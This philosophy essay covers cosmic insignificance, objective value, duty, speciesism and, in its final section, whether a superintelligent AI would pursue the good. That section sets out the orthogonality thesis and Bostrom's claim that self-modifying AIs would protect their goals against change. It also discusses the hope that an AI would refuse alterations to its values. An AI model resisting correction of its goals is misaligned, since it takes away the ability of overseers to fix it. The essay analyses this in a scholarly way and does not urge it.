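The fact that the laws of nature don't refer to good or bad doesn't tell us how likely a disaster is, because such laws can still make some good things likely. As Kahane points out, natural selection doesn't aim at anything valuable, but it has produced creatures that feel pleasure, learn about the world and love each other. It has also produced predators and parasites. To find out how safe humans are, we have to study particular dangers, such as asteroids, epidemics and wars.

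Yudkowsky also thinks that although people can't change the laws of physics, they can protect themselves by building what he calls guardrails. A seat belt, for example, protects a driver even though the universe is indifferent to whether she lives.

### Debts between people

People can owe things to each other even if the universe owes them nothing. If Ana agreed to pay Ben twenty dollars, her debt comes from that agreement and doesn't depend on the universe owing anyone anything.

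The conclusion would be true if all duties came from God's commands and there were no God, because then nobody would have any duties. But this argument depends on both that theory of duty and atheism. Someone who accepts the theory and believes in God can agree that the universe owes nobody anything and still think that Ana has to pay Ben back.

The conclusion may seem more natural than it is because "the world" is ambiguous. People usually say "The world doesn't owe you a living" to somebody they think expects too much help, and by "the world" they mean other people, such as relatives, employers or taxpayers. These people are agents, so they could owe somebody a living. Whether they do is a question about justice, and the universe's lack of duties doesn't help to answer it.

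People also expect decent treatment from each other without assuming that the universe favors them. Edge's *The Mattering Instinct* describes how indignant people become when others treat them as if their lives didn't matter. It adds that being committed to the importance of your own life doesn't mean presuming that you matter to the universe.

### Is there a test to fail?

Many people have felt that humans don't matter because the universe is so big and so indifferent to them. In 1903 the philosopher Bertrand Russell lamented that matter is "blind to good and evil" and that the human race is doomed. His friend Frank Ramsey was less impressed by size. He said that he took no credit for weighing nearly seventeen stone (about 240 pounds), and that the stars may be large but they can't think or love.

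Bernard Williams, a British philosopher, thought Russell's lament was confused. In *The Human Prejudice*, he observes that Renaissance thinkers disagreed about how good humans were, but nearly all thought humans had a definite importance in the scheme of things. Some celebrated humans as the most perfect of God's creatures. Martin Luther thought humans were wretched sinners whose wretchedness still greatly concerned God. Williams suspects that Russell kept the assumption that humans have a cosmic rank and merely made the rank extremely low.

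Williams thinks humans have no cosmic rank, because there is no cosmic point of view from which anything could be important or unimportant. He says that people who despair over their insignificance confuse failing a test with there being no test. Humans are still important from their own point of view, and Williams uses this to defend siding with our own species.

His argument is good against the view that humans matter only if the universe cares about them. Suppose the universe cared about an enormous lifeless planet instead of the Earth. Fileva, in *Is it hubris to think we matter?*, says this would show that something was wrong with the universe's priorities, not ours. Trisel compares the problem to one that Plato raised about the gods. If the universe's preferences made things right, torturing a child would be right if the universe happened to prefer it. If the universe preferred things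 because they were already right, its preferences wouldn't be what made them right.

But realists don't need the universe to care. They think the fawn's pain is bad even though nobody is watching, and Williams has to show that this is also a mistake. He suggests that people who call it "simply better" for the world to contain rational beings imagine that the universe is cheering those beings on. Grau (2016), in *A Sensible Speciesism?*, discusses a reply by the bioethicist Julian Savulescu, who says people can appeal to the badness of suffering without believing in any cosmic order. Grau thinks Williams would probably reject this too, if it means that suffering gives people reasons to act regardless of what they care about. So Williams's argument won't persuade many people who weren't already inclined to doubt moral realism.

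Russell's lament also can't support the claim that nothing matters. He calls matter blind to good and evil, which presupposes that good and evil exist. Showing that nothing matters would take an argument like Mackie's, that there are no reasons of the kind moral claims require. Kahane (2013), in *Our Cosmic Insignificance*, points out that such an argument has nothing to do with the size of the universe. If this universe contains no objective value, a universe the size of a matchbox would contain none either.

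### Nagel and the absurd

The American philosopher Thomas Nagel thought that life is absurd, but he rejected the usual reasons for thinking so. In a 1971 essay, he considered the complaint that nothing we do now will matter in a million years. He replied that, by the same token, nothing that will be true in a million years matters now, including the fact that our actions won't matter then. He also argued that being bigger wouldn't make our lives less absurd, and that a life that is absurd for seventy years would be infinitely absurd if it lasted forever.

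Nagel thought the absurdity of human life comes from a conflict between two ways of seeing one's life. People can't help taking their lives seriously, and they worry about their jobs, their health and what the neighbors think. They can also step back and see all of these concerns as arbitrary or open to doubt, but they keep worrying even then. A mouse's life isn't absurd in this way, because a mouse can't step back from it.

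The French writer Albert Camus saw the absurdity in the clash between what people want from the world and what they get. *Absurd Relations* contrasts this with Nagel's view that the collision is "within ourselves". A more helpful universe might cure the problem if Camus was right, but not if Nagel was, because people could still step back from whatever the universe gave them and ask why that mattered.

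Nagel didn't think this called for despair. He argued that if nothing matters from the detached point of view, then neither does the fact that nothing matters, and he recommended responding with irony.

Stepping back may not make everything look arbitrary. A woman who steps back from her career may start to wonder why she wanted to be a regional manager. If she steps back from the fawn's agony, she may still see it as bad. She can ask whether it really is bad, but being able to ask isn't a reason to think it isn't.

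### How much else is out there?

Kahane thinks that Williams and many other philosophers have misunderstood the worry about cosmic insignificance because they assume that asking whether humans are cosmically important means asking whether there are objective values. For Kahane, taking the cosmic point of view just means considering everything, everywhere, and doesn't involve any claim about the source of value.

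An anti-realist can ask about cosmic importance too, because, like O'Neill's emotivist, she can apply her current attitudes to any time or place.

Kahane also distinguishes importance from value. A stain on your suit may be a real misfortune, but it would be wrong to dwell on it in the middle of a terrible accident. The stain is as bad as before, but less important because there is something much worse to attend to. In the same way, the playwright Ben Jonson would have been a more important figure if Shakespeare had died young, even if Jonson's plays had been no better.

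Kahane, in *Importance, Value, and Causal Impact*, sets out an argument about cosmic importance that goes roughly as follows:

1. How important a thing is in some domain depends on how much difference it makes to the total non-instrumental value there, compared with other things.
2. So how important a thing is on the cosmic scale depends on how much difference it makes to the value of the whole universe.
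3. If only one thing in the universe had non-instrumental value, it would make all the difference to the value of the universe.
4. Life on Earth has non-instrumental value.
5. So if nothing outside the Earth has such value, life on Earth is as important as anything could be.

The argument applies to deer and toads as well as humans. To conclude that humans in particular are cosmically important, Kahane adds that human lives and achievements matter more than those of other animals. Even someone who rejects that claim has to admit that humans have a large effect on whether other animals flourish.

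If humans are alone, whether the universe as a whole is good or bad depends partly on them, and their extinction could end intelligent life everywhere. Kahane adds that being the only ones would make humans more valuable, as a damaged antique statue is worth more if no others like it survive. He doesn't think this should make anybody proud, because being more important than cosmic dust isn't much of an achievement, and even a snail's dim awareness would be precious if there were no other minds in the universe.

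Kahane also thinks it would not especially matter that the intelligent beings were human. Others as good or better could have evolved instead, and some people who would welcome AI in humanity's place argue along similar lines. But as far as we know, no others did evolve. Kahane concludes that if we are alone, we have a reason to avoid extinction beyond our own interest in staying alive.

Kahane assumes that if we are not alone, there are probably very many others. Humans would then contribute only a tiny share of the value in the universe, and their extinction would make little difference to the total. Their greatest achievements might look feeble beside those of older civilizations. But a burn would hurt just as much and be just as bad, though it would account for a smaller share of the attention that everything deserves.

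Whether humans are cosmically important depends on how much other life the universe contains, which nobody knows. Our galaxy has hundreds of billions of stars, many of them with planets, but so far there is no evidence of life beyond Earth. The answer is clearer for individuals. Each of us shares the Earth with billions of other people, so hardly anyone is important even on the scale of one planet.

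### Objections to Kahane's argument

The pessimist philosopher David Benatar objects that we can't be important on the cosmic scale because nothing we do has much effect beyond the Earth. Kahane replies that effects matter only if they make things better or worse. A supernova can transform a huge region of space and still be unimportant if nobody lives there. A part can also affect the value of a whole without affecting the other parts. If a library has only one readable book, that book determines how good the library is for readers, even though it has no effect on the other books.

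Benatar also complains that if humans are immensely important, toads must be impressively important too. Kahane accepts this, and asks us to imagine holding a toad and knowing that nothing remotely like it exists outside the Earth.

Moore's unseen beauty is a more serious problem. If a canyon that nobody sees has even a little value for its own sake, the trillions of canyons that may exist on distant planets could together be worth more than all the life on Earth. Kahane thinks it would be absurd to look at the night sky and feel insignificant because of those canyons. He says we must accept either that unseen canyons have no value or that no number of them could outweigh the value of thinking and feeling beings. The younger Moore could accept only the second claim, which needs more support than the absurdity of denying it, since small amounts of value usually add up.

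The definition of importance also has an odd consequence. Suppose that we are alone in the universe and that all the good and bad on Earth exactly cancel out. Then life on Earth would seem to make no difference to the universe's total value. But it would be strange to call that life unimportant when it included great happiness and terrible suffering. Kahane could answer by counting the good and the bad separately instead of only the balance.

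Someone who sides with Williams may refuse to add up value across the universe. Kahane thinks that even someone who believes things can only be good or bad for someone can make the comparison, by adding up how much difference things make to everybody. But Kraut's problem with deer and bare rock arises again when we compare with a universe that never contained any life.

### If God made the universe

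According to traditional theism, a benevolent God made the universe for a purpose and cares about every person in it. Such a God would be an agent, and so could owe humans something. God might have obligations to humans, as a parent does to the children she brings into the world. Or life might be a gift, which nobody has a claim to.

Humans could be the most important beings in the universe only if God doesn't exist, though people often assume that theism would give humans that status. Kahane notes that God would be far more valuable than any human, and that there might be angels in between. God's existence would, however, mean that somebody was looking after humans.

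The main objection to theism is that terrible things happen that seem to serve no purpose, like the fawn's death in a fire started by lightning. If God would prevent anything bad enough, it is hard to see why God didn't prevent that. Theists have suggested that suffering is necessary for some greater good, such as an orderly world or human freedom, though human freedom doesn't seem to explain the fawn's death.

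Even people who find this objection convincing may wish that there were a God. Kahane argues that this wish is a mistake, because there are two things it could mean and neither is what the person wants:

- The world might be just as it is now, with all the same plagues and massacres, but they would all be justified by some greater good. An atheist who thinks that nothing could justify the Holocaust would have to wish that morality were different. Kahane thinks this is like wishing that murder weren't bad.
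- The world might never have contained those horrors. But then history would have gone so differently that none of the victims would have been born, and neither would we. Humans might not even have evolved, since evolution involved so much suffering and death.

Someone thinking of a child with cancer wants that child to be well. In one of Kahane's worlds the child still has cancer, and in the other the child doesn't exist. He suggests a less ambitious wish, such as that a plague had ended sooner or that people had been kinder.

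Kahane assumes from the start that theists' explanations of suffering fail, so this isn't an argument against theism. The argument also leaves a reason to wish for the better world. Kahane admits that such a world would be better, though not for us, so someone who believes in goodness simpliciter can wish for it even if she wouldn't exist in it.

### A purpose that leaves humans out

Tim Mulgan, a philosopher who has defended a position between theism and atheism, thinks the universe may have a purpose that has nothing to do with humans. In *What If God Is Just Not That Into You?*, he calls this "ananthropocentric purposivism". On this view, God may have made the universe for some reason, or the universe may exist simply because it is good that it should, but humans are an accident in either case.

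Mulgan draws on arguments from both theists and atheists. Theists say that we need God to explain why there is something rather than nothing, or why the universe is suitable for life. Physicists have found that life would be impossible if certain physical constants had been slightly different, and the philosopher Philip Goff, in an interview with the John Templeton Foundation, treats this as evidence of a cosmic purpose. Mulgan replies that these arguments show at most that there is some God, not that God is benevolent. Atheists point to suffering and to how small a part of the universe humans occupy. Mulgan replies that this shows at most that there is no God who cares about humans. If both sets of arguments succeed, the universe has a purpose that does not involve humans.

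But both sets of arguments have to succeed. An atheist can say that the universe has no explanation, or that there are many universes and we naturally find ourselves in one where life is possible. A theist can say that suffering has a justification we don't understand. If either of them is right, Mulgan's argument fails. He thinks the evidence is ambiguous enough that theism, atheism and his own view are all reasonable.

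Mulgan adds that we should distrust views that comfort us, and he finds his own view the most unsettling, since it implies that something matters but we don't. We do have reason to be less confident in comforting views, but that isn't evidence for unsettling ones, because the truth is no more likely to be disappointing than pleasing.

It is also hard to see how a morally perfect God could be indifferent to suffering. If the fawn's pain is bad, such a God would presumably care about it. Mulgan could say that God is not perfect, but then it is less clear why we should admire God's purposes. He could instead say that the pain of deer and humans is too insignificant for God to care about. To accept that, most people would have to give up one of the moral beliefs they are surest of.

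Mulgan himself thinks the deepest challenge is whether such a purpose could make any difference to us. He says he hasn't converted anybody, so in his book he invents seven characters who explain how the view has changed their lives. He thinks it would give people a new reason to study cosmology, mathematics or anything else that might reveal the purpose. They could admire God even if God took no interest in them. If they learned what the purpose was, they could also change their priorities. For example, if God made the universe because complex things can come from simple mathematical laws, people might have more reason to create complex and orderly things and less reason to pursue frivolous pleasures.

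But a cosmic purpose doesn't automatically give people a reason to serve it. Nagel imagined us discovering that other creatures were raising us for food. We would then have a purpose in a larger scheme, and it wouldn't make our lives any more meaningful. Mulgan can answer that his God's purpose is good because God is responding to objective values. In that case the values, rather than the purpose, give people reasons, and they would do so even if the universe had no purpose.

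## If something is good in itself, must humans promote it?

Suppose it would be good for a hundred happy deer to live in a valley that now has none. It doesn't obviously follow that anybody ought to put them there. Someone could agree that the deer would make the world better and still deny that people have to make the world better in every way they can. Any argument from what is valuable to what people should do has to address this gap.

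### Moore and Ross on duty

Moore thought there was no gap between goodness and duty. In *Principia Ethica* he held that calling an action a duty just means that it will produce more good than anything else the person could do. According to *Ethics, History of*, it is puzzling that he did not use his own "open question" argument against this claim. He had used that argument to show that "good" doesn't mean "pleasant". If it did, asking whether a pleasant thing is good would be as silly as asking whether a pleasant thing is pleasant, but it is a sensible question.

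The same test applies to duty. A surgeon could kill one healthy patient and use the organs to save five others. Someone who is certain that this would produce the most good can still sensibly ask whether the surgeon ought to do it. Moore later stopped claiming that "duty" means producing the most good, but he still thought people should always produce as much good as possible, whoever has it and wherever it occurs. This principle is called impartial promotion.

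The principle is attractive because it seems odd to say that someone was right to choose the worse of two outcomes, but it is demanding. Hooker, in *Moral Theory & its Role in Everyday Moral Thought and Action*, describes a strict version in which an act is wrong whenever some alternative would have produced more value. On this version, a nurse does wrong if she plays cards on Saturday when she could have worked an extra shift and given the money to famine relief. Paul Russell, in *Bernard Williams*, explains that Williams objected to theories like this because they ignore that each person has their own life to lead. Williams thought that people's particular attachments and projects give them a reason to go on living, and that a morality that left no room for these would defeat itself.

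Ross was as sure as the younger Moore that some things are good whatever anyone thinks, but he didn't accept impartial promotion. He thought producing good is one duty among several, along with keeping promises and not injuring people. Each is a "prima facie" duty, meaning that it holds other things being equal but a stronger duty can override it. Hurka (2014), in *Sidgwick on Consequentialism and Deontology*, argues that Sidgwick's attack on deontology, the view that some acts are right or wrong apart from how much good they do, failed largely because he had not clearly grasped this idea. The claim that a promise always counts for something is much harder to refute than the rule that nobody may ever break one, since breaking a promise might save a life.

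On Ross's view, the good of the deer would give people some reason to stock the valley. But a ranger who had promised to spend the week repairing a bridge might still have to do that instead.

### O'Neill's bridge

O'Neill thinks that value creates even less of a duty than Ross supposed. In O'Neill's example, a gardener has no obligation to help her greenfly flourish. He concludes that the gap is between facts and what people ought to do, not between facts and values, since some statements about value are factual.

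He considers two ways to bridge it. One is a duty to maximise the total flourishing of everything that can flourish, but it is hard to say how many healthy greenfly are worth one healthy oak.

The total would also include the flourishing of dictatorships and the AIDS virus, which O'Neill refuses to count, just as a hedonist's total includes the pleasure a sadist gets from hurting people. But dictatorships and viruses show only that what is good for a particular thing may give nobody a reason to promote it, not that something could be good simpliciter and give nobody a reason to bring it about.

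O'Neill prefers an answer based on Aristotle, the same idea he used to criticize the last man. People ought to promote the flourishing of many other living things because caring about them is part of a good human life. He admits that this is only a "promissory note", but he suggests how the argument might go. An egoist who wants only money, honors and bodily pleasure has a poor life because it contains a narrow range of goods. Caring about nature would broaden a person's life.

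This doesn't seem to be enough for a duty. Imagine a pianist who has close friends, raises two children, reads widely and takes no interest in any living thing that isn't human. Her life is already broad. Caring about forests might add to it, but so might learning Greek, and nobody thinks she has to do that. Yet if she came across the burning fawn and could easily free it, most people would think she ought to, whether or not it broadened her life.

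O'Neill says that a good life includes care for many living things but not all, so he also has to explain why it includes care for forests but not for the virus. If the reason is something about forests, it could explain why people should protect them without any mention of human flourishing. Otherwise, it is hard to see why a good life should include caring about them.

O'Neill's comparison with friendship doesn't establish a duty either. A man with no friends is missing something good, but he hasn't necessarily failed in any duty. The same may be true of the pianist. O'Neill may be right that caring about nature makes human lives better, but he hasn't shown that every duty toward nature must depend on this.

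### Does she have a reason?

Suppose the pianist sees that the fawn is in agony and says she doesn't care. Williams thought that whether she has a reason to free it depends on her motivations. As Grau explains, Williams held that a person has a reason to do something only if sound deliberation could lead her to it from the motivations she already has. Philosophers call this view internalism about reasons.

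The view is less permissive than it sounds. Williams counted loyalties, long-term projects and patterns of emotion among a person's motivations, and let deliberation include imagination. If the pianist can't bear to hear a dog whimper, and would feel the same about the fawn if she pictured what was happening to it, then she has a reason to free it now, even though she feels no urge to. But if no sound deliberation could lead her from what she cares about to helping the fawn, she has no reason to help, though Williams could still call her callous.

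His view has some appeal because a reason is supposed to be something a person could act on. If no amount of clear thinking would move the pianist to help, then telling her she has a reason to help may only express our wish that she were different.

Savulescu gives the realist reply that the badness of pain is itself a reason to relieve it, whether or not anyone disapproves of it. He objects that on Williams's view, parents who didn't care about their children would have no reason to care about them. Grau thinks this is unfair, since there are many ways deliberation could lead such parents to care. But it might not lead every parent to care, and Williams has to say that any exceptions have no reason to care. A realist can say that they have a reason but fail to respond to it, much as someone who can't follow a proof may still have a good reason to believe the theorem.

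Grau complains that Savulescu asserts such reasons exist without arguing for them. Parfit's argument about agony on future Tuesdays defends them better, though it concerns a person's own pain.

If Williams is right, not everyone has a reason to promote value impartially, because some people care about nothing that would lead them to do so. Realism allows that everyone could have such a reason, but realists would still have to show that people do. Grau points out that if some reasons don't depend on anyone's motivations, one of them could be a reason for humans to care especially about humans.

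### "It's a human being"

When people hear that human beings are trapped in a burning building, they try to rescue them without first asking how intelligent they are. In *The Human Prejudice*, Williams argues that "it's a human being" is a reason to help and needs no further justification. He means only that humans are more important to us, not to the universe.

Singer and other critics call this attitude speciesism. They argue that a racist could defend himself in the same way, by saying that white people matter more to him because they are "one of us".

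Williams first answers that racists have seldom given race alone as their reason. When challenged, they claimed that black people were less intelligent or morally weaker, claims that were both false and convenient. People who favor humans don't usually rely on a claim of this kind. Savulescu replies that this is an accident of history. Racists could have simply said "he's white", and they would have been no better. Savulescu seems right, and Williams himself admits that the difference doesn't prove that favoring humans isn't a prejudice.

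Williams's other answer is more persuasive. A white man who thinks that the only question about black people is how "we" should treat "them" is already prejudiced, because they can argue with him and have as much say as he does in how everyone should live together. With animals, Williams says, how we should treat them is the only question there could be, since they can't ask for a justification or give one. This distinguishes racism from favoring humans, but it doesn't show that animals deserve less. Newborn babies can't ask for a justification either, and adults don't take this as permission to neglect them. Williams accepts that people should extend their sympathy to animals, and that critics of speciesism often have a point about particular policies.

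Williams also asks Singer why superior mental powers, such as self-awareness, should matter when being human doesn't. Singer thinks these powers make it generally worse to kill a person than another animal. If they matter because we value them, then being human should matter too, since we also value human beings. Singer can reply that suffering is what ultimately matters, that it matters to whoever suffers it, and that an impartial observer would care about all of it equally.

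Williams doubts that anyone has seriously imagined being such an observer. Someone who felt all the world's suffering as vividly as her own would find it unbearable, and he thinks she would destroy the planet if she could. Singer and Savulescu answer that she would feel all the happiness as well. Grau doubts that this would console her much. Even if Grau is right, this shows only that being the observer would be horrible. A surgeon who felt every patient's pain couldn't operate, but that pain would still matter just as much.

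### The benevolent aliens

Williams ends with a story about aliens who are kind, reasonable and much better than we are at running peaceful societies. They have found that peace requires limits on how far each species asserts itself, so they will painlessly remove our prejudices and, where necessary, some of our cultural peculiarities. Some humans want to cooperate, while others organize a resistance under the slogan "Defend humanity".

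In Williams's harder version of the case, the aliens, who are fair-minded and know our history well, conclude that we can't reform and that this part of the universe will never get better until somebody removes us. Williams doubts that a person who has given up the human prejudice could be sure of having any good reason to object. He thinks the only question left would be "Which side are you on?"

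Singer replies, as Grau quotes him, "I'm on the side that does what is right". He thinks it far-fetched that fair-minded judges could find no alternative to removing us, but if there really were none, he says we should reject our tribal instincts and accept being removed. Savulescu suggests that people could resist out of self-interest even if morality favored the aliens. Grau objects that this changes the subject, because Williams was asking whether resistance could be morally right.

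Appealing to loyalty is harder here than it was with animals. The aliens can argue, so by Williams's own standard, a person who thought only about how "we" should treat "them" would be making a serious mistake. But the resistance may not need to appeal to loyalty. Suppose the aliens left humans alone and wiped out some other quarrelsome, intelligent species on a distant planet. Many people would object to that too, and loyalty to humanity can't be the reason. They would say it is wrong to kill innocent beings just to improve the universe. Ross could say the same and be on the side that does what is right. So the story is a better argument against impartial promotion than for favoring humans.

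A purer test of loyalty is a case in which the aliens force nobody, but offer each adult a painless treatment that would make people more peaceful and less recognizably human. One woman agrees that the world would be a little better if she accepted, but refuses because she wants human life to continue in something like its present form. She is acting out of loyalty to humanity, and she does not seem to be doing anything wrong.

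### Favoring someone without ranking them higher

The woman doesn't have to think that humans are worth more than aliens. Suppose two girls are drowning, each girl's father is on the shore, and each man has time to save only one of them. Most people think each father may save his own daughter. If the first man's daughter were more valuable, and value settled whom to save, the second man would also have to save her and let his own child drown, which nobody believes.

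In the same way, a human firefighter might be allowed to save a human before an equally intelligent alien, while an alien firefighter could save the alien first. Someone who thinks human lives have more value has to say that the human's life should count for more to the alien firefighter too. Williams needs only the claim that each firefighter may save their own kind first, and he rejects the claim that human lives have more value.

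The permission has limits. A father may swim to his own daughter first, but he may not take the life jacket off the other girl. Similarly, a permission to help humans first might justify building hospitals before rescuing deer, but it would be a poor defense of hurting animals for cheap meat. Justifying that harm would take a further argument, such as that animals' suffering counts for less.

It is also unclear how strong the permission is. A father has loved and looked after his daughter for years, whereas most humans are strangers to each other. Grau reports that Savulescu, following the philosopher Jeff McMahan, sometimes allows slight partiality toward humans because of special relations. A racist might claim a similar permission for his own race. One reply is that children need parents who care especially about them, and that racial favoritism does nothing comparable for anybody. But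 then defenders of the human prejudice have to explain what good that prejudice does, and it isn't enough to remark, as Williams does, that we already have an idea of loyalty to our species.

### Three rangers

Even impartial people who agree about how valuable something is can disagree about what its value requires of them. Suppose that happy deer are good simpliciter. Three rangers agree that a valley contains a hundred deer and that the rest of each deer's life is worth 10 units, or 1,000 in total. No person will gain or lose anything from what the rangers do.

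The first ranger thinks that people should *respect* valuable things, which means not destroying them. The second thinks that people should *preserve* them, which means losing as few of the existing ones as possible. The third accepts impartial promotion and wants to *maximise* the total. They face three decisions:

- They could painlessly kill the herd and replace it with 150 deer of a smaller breed, whose lives would also be worth 10 units each. The total would rise from 1,000 to 1,500.
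- Five deer carry an infection that is harmless to them but will kill forty others. Shooting the five would lose 50 units and save 400.
- The next valley is empty and could support another hundred deer, which would add 1,000 units.

| | Replace the herd | Shoot the five carriers | Stock the empty valley |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Respect** | Forbidden | Forbidden | Optional |
| **Preserve** | Forbidden | Required | Optional |
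| **Maximise** | Required | Required | Required |

The rangers agree about all the values, so learning more about how good deer are would not settle their dispute. The third ranger can ask the first why it is better to let forty deer die than to shoot five, if deer are worth protecting. The first can ask in reply whether the third thinks the living deer matter at all, or are just containers for value.

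Many people would shoot the five deer but would never shoot five human carriers to save forty other people. Perhaps they think that human lives call for respect and that deer need only preservation. A maximiser might instead say the difference is that shooting people would cause fear and mistrust. This doesn't seem to be the whole explanation, because most people would still object to the shooting even if nobody ever found out.

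The third ranger also has to think about wolves. Williams thought it was crazy to suppose that humans should stop animals from harming each other. McMahan, whom Grau quotes, is inclined to accept that we have reason to want all carnivorous species to die out, if this required little sacrifice from us. A person can think a fawn's pain is just as bad when a wolf causes it as when a fire does and still agree with Williams, but she then has to deny that people should prevent everything bad that they can.

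### The Conguillío Statement

Ecologists have recently been arguing about the same step from value to duty. In February 2024, a group of them met in Conguillío National Park in Chile to discuss their profession's values. The meeting led to *The Conguillío Statement on the values and responsibilities of ecologists*, which has more than thirty authors. In it, Arnillas, Stotz and colleagues describe taking care of Nature as ecologists' core collective duty. One responsibility they list is to "consider the intrinsic value of natural ecosystems".

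Jonathan Newman, another ecologist, wrote a reply whose title has become milder over successive drafts. The first draft was titled *No, ecosystems do not have intrinsic value!*, a later one *Intrinsic value as a topic of argument, not a premise of policy*, and the latest *Intrinsic Value and Its Commitments*.

Newman accepts that people can value ecosystems for their own sake, but thinks that this creates duties only to those people. The middle draft uses the example of a coffee cup that your mother drank from every day until she died. Someone who deliberately smashes it wrongs you, not the cup. Newman argues that ecologists can claim a duty that binds people who don't care about ecosystems only if the value of ecosystems is objective. The usual grounds for objective value include consciousness, interests and a welfare of one's own, and ecosystems have none of these. An ecosystem can work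 well or badly, but neither is good or bad for the ecosystem itself.

The cup is a good example, and Newman is right that the Statement doesn't say which kind of value it means. But Newman assumes too quickly that if an ecosystem had objective value, damaging it would wrong the ecosystem. Moore thought his beautiful, empty world was objectively good, but he didn't think anyone could wrong a mountain. A person might have a duty not to destroy a forest without owing that duty to the forest, just as Ana might have a duty not to burn her painting.

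The Statement also requires less than Newman's argument suggests, because ecologists can consider a thing's value and then decide that something else matters more. *Strengthening responsibilities to face global crises* (Arnillas, Stotz and colleagues, 2026), a later article, calls the Statement a working document and bases it on an ethics of care, comparing ecologists' relationship with Nature to a nurse's with a patient. A nurse has special duties to her patients because she is their nurse, not because they are more valuable than other sick people. If ecologists' duties are like that, they come partly from the job, and members of the public would need some other reason to share them.

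In Newman's main test case, officials make a rainforest a strict reserve because of its intrinsic value, and forbid the Indigenous community that has lived there for generations to hunt or clear land. If both the forest and the community's way of life have intrinsic value, saying so doesn't settle what to do. The same is true when two patients need the last dose of a drug, and nobody concludes that patients have no value. Newman accepts that there can be several kinds of value, and asks only for some account of how to weigh them. The Statement offers a little help, since it also tells ecologists to respect local communities' rights and customs.

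The three rangers would give the officials different advice. The first would tell them not to wreck either the forest or the community, which might mean allowing small clearings and keeping out loggers. The second would ask how much of the forest and of the community's way of life each policy would destroy. The third might tell them to move everyone out or to let the community clear more land, but would first have to know how many acres of forest the community's way of life is worth.

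## Would a more intelligent machine find out what is valuable?

Nobody knows how many acres of forest a community's way of life is worth. But if the question has an answer that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, perhaps a machine much more intelligent than any person could work it out. Some people go further and expect that an AGI would discover what is good and then do it, which would be an excellent reason to build one. Their argument goes roughly like this:

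1. Some things are good or bad whatever anyone thinks of them.
2. A sufficiently intelligent machine would find out which things these are.
3. Anyone who finds out that something is good is moved to pursue it.
4. In a sufficiently intelligent machine, this motive would be stronger than any other.
5. So a sufficiently intelligent machine would pursue what is good.

Even if moral realism is true and the fawn's pain is bad whatever anyone thinks, a more intelligent machine could fail to notice this, notice but not care, or care a little but still do something else. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) points out that philosophers dispute whether intelligent beings would converge on the same moral insights, and that an AI with these insights might not act on them.

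### The sand counter

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) imagines an AI whose only final goal (a goal pursued for its own sake) is to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. According to his orthogonality thesis, almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, so the sand counter could be far more intelligent than any human.

Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. His example is Parfit's man who doesn't care about agony on future Tuesdays. This man may be irrational, but he could still be brilliant at planning, for instance by booking all his dental work for Tuesdays.

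The orthogonality thesis is compatible with moral realism. Bostrom describes several ways in which there could be moral facts and the sand counter could still go on counting:

- Hume thought that beliefs can't move anyone to act without a desire. If he was right, the machine could believe that the fawn's pain is bad and have no inclination to do anything about it.
- Moral beliefs might move whoever has them, but the machine's desire to count sand could be stronger.
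- The machine might never form the relevant beliefs, because understanding moral facts could take some ability that planning doesn't.

Armstrong argues in *General Purpose Intelligence* that, with some exceptions, high intelligence puts very little constraint on an AI's possible goals. He admits that the orthogonality thesis is false if taken literally, because a machine whose main goal was to be less intelligent wouldn't stay intelligent for long, and a machine that needed twenty years to check its goal would never get anything done.

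If every superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than any human, had to end up caring about morality, then even engineers who knew this and tried everything they could think of to prevent it would fail. Armstrong thinks it very unlikely that they would. He also considers an "oracle", a superintelligent AI that only answers questions, and does so accurately. Somebody could connect an oracle to a simpler machine built to count sand. The simpler machine would use the oracle to predict the result of each possible action, then choose the action that led to the most counting. The two together would be a superintelligent sand counter, so anyone who thinks a superintelligent sand counter is impossible has to say that oracles are impossible too.

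A believer in the argument from realism could reply that a sufficiently intelligent oracle would refuse to help. That would be true only if no one could build a machine that predicted things very well and didn't care what people did with its predictions. Programs already predict the weather and play chess without caring about anything, and Armstrong quotes someone who asked how good a chess computer would have to be before it started feeding the hungry.

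### Is the thesis too easy to defend?

If intelligence is only skill at reaching goals, it doesn't guarantee good ones. People who expect AGI to be good usually have a richer idea of intelligence in mind. Moral philosophy is intellectual work, so an AGI could presumably follow a moral argument as well as a philosopher can. This makes it more plausible that the machine would find out what is good, if anyone can, but not that it would care. Many people agree with an argument that they should give more to charity and still don't do it.

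Some critics of the thesis think being an agent at all commits you to morality. Armstrong mentions A. Kornai, who builds on the philosopher Alan Gewirth. Gewirth argued, roughly, that every agent needs freedom and well-being to achieve anything, must therefore claim a right to them, and contradicts itself if it denies other agents the same right. His argument resembles Korsgaard's and has the same weakness. The sand counter needs freedom to count sand, and it can see that you need freedom for your own purposes, but it doesn't follow that it has any reason to let you have it. Even if it contradicted itself by denying you that right, it might keep counting sand.

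Another objection is that the thesis is only about which machines could exist, not which ones engineers are likely to build. Engineers train AI systems on human writing and reward answers that people approve of, so an AGI might well care about many of the things that people care about. Armstrong can accept this, because he thinks the thesis is mainly a warning to designers not to rely on intelligence alone. The objection seems right, but it abandons the argument from realism. If a machine behaves well because of how people trained it, it would do so whether or not there were any moral facts.

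Bostrom also expects that most machines able to rewrite themselves would protect their goals rather than examine them and drop the silly ones. If the sand counter came to care about deer, it would count less sand, so by its present standards the change would be a mistake. People reason the same way about values they are proud of. Sekatskaya (2026), in *Against Coercion*, imagines a "Psychopathy Pill" that would make people stop caring about babies. Anyone who cares about babies now would refuse it, even for a reward, and she hopes that an AI that cared about humans would refuse to delete its concern for the same reason. But the sand counter could use this reasoning to refuse a pill that would make it care about babies.

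### Theorems and the proof checker

Sekatskaya sees "a decent chance", though no certainty, that humans and AI will come to agree about morality if moral truths are real in the way mathematical truths are. A human, an alien and an AI who each prove a theorem correctly will all get the same result.

This comparison is more encouraging than it used to be, because AI has become extremely good at mathematics. In August 2026, according to Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026), an employee asked the company's AI model, Claude, to attempt the Riemann hypothesis, a problem dating from 1859. Claude failed to solve it, but improved a longstanding result about how much of the hypothesis must be true. In September, an OpenAI model proved that the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can "blow up" and give infinite speeds. As of December 2026,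 AI systems can answer questions that defeated the best mathematicians for generations. If ethics were hard only because people aren't clever enough, AI should soon be making progress there too.

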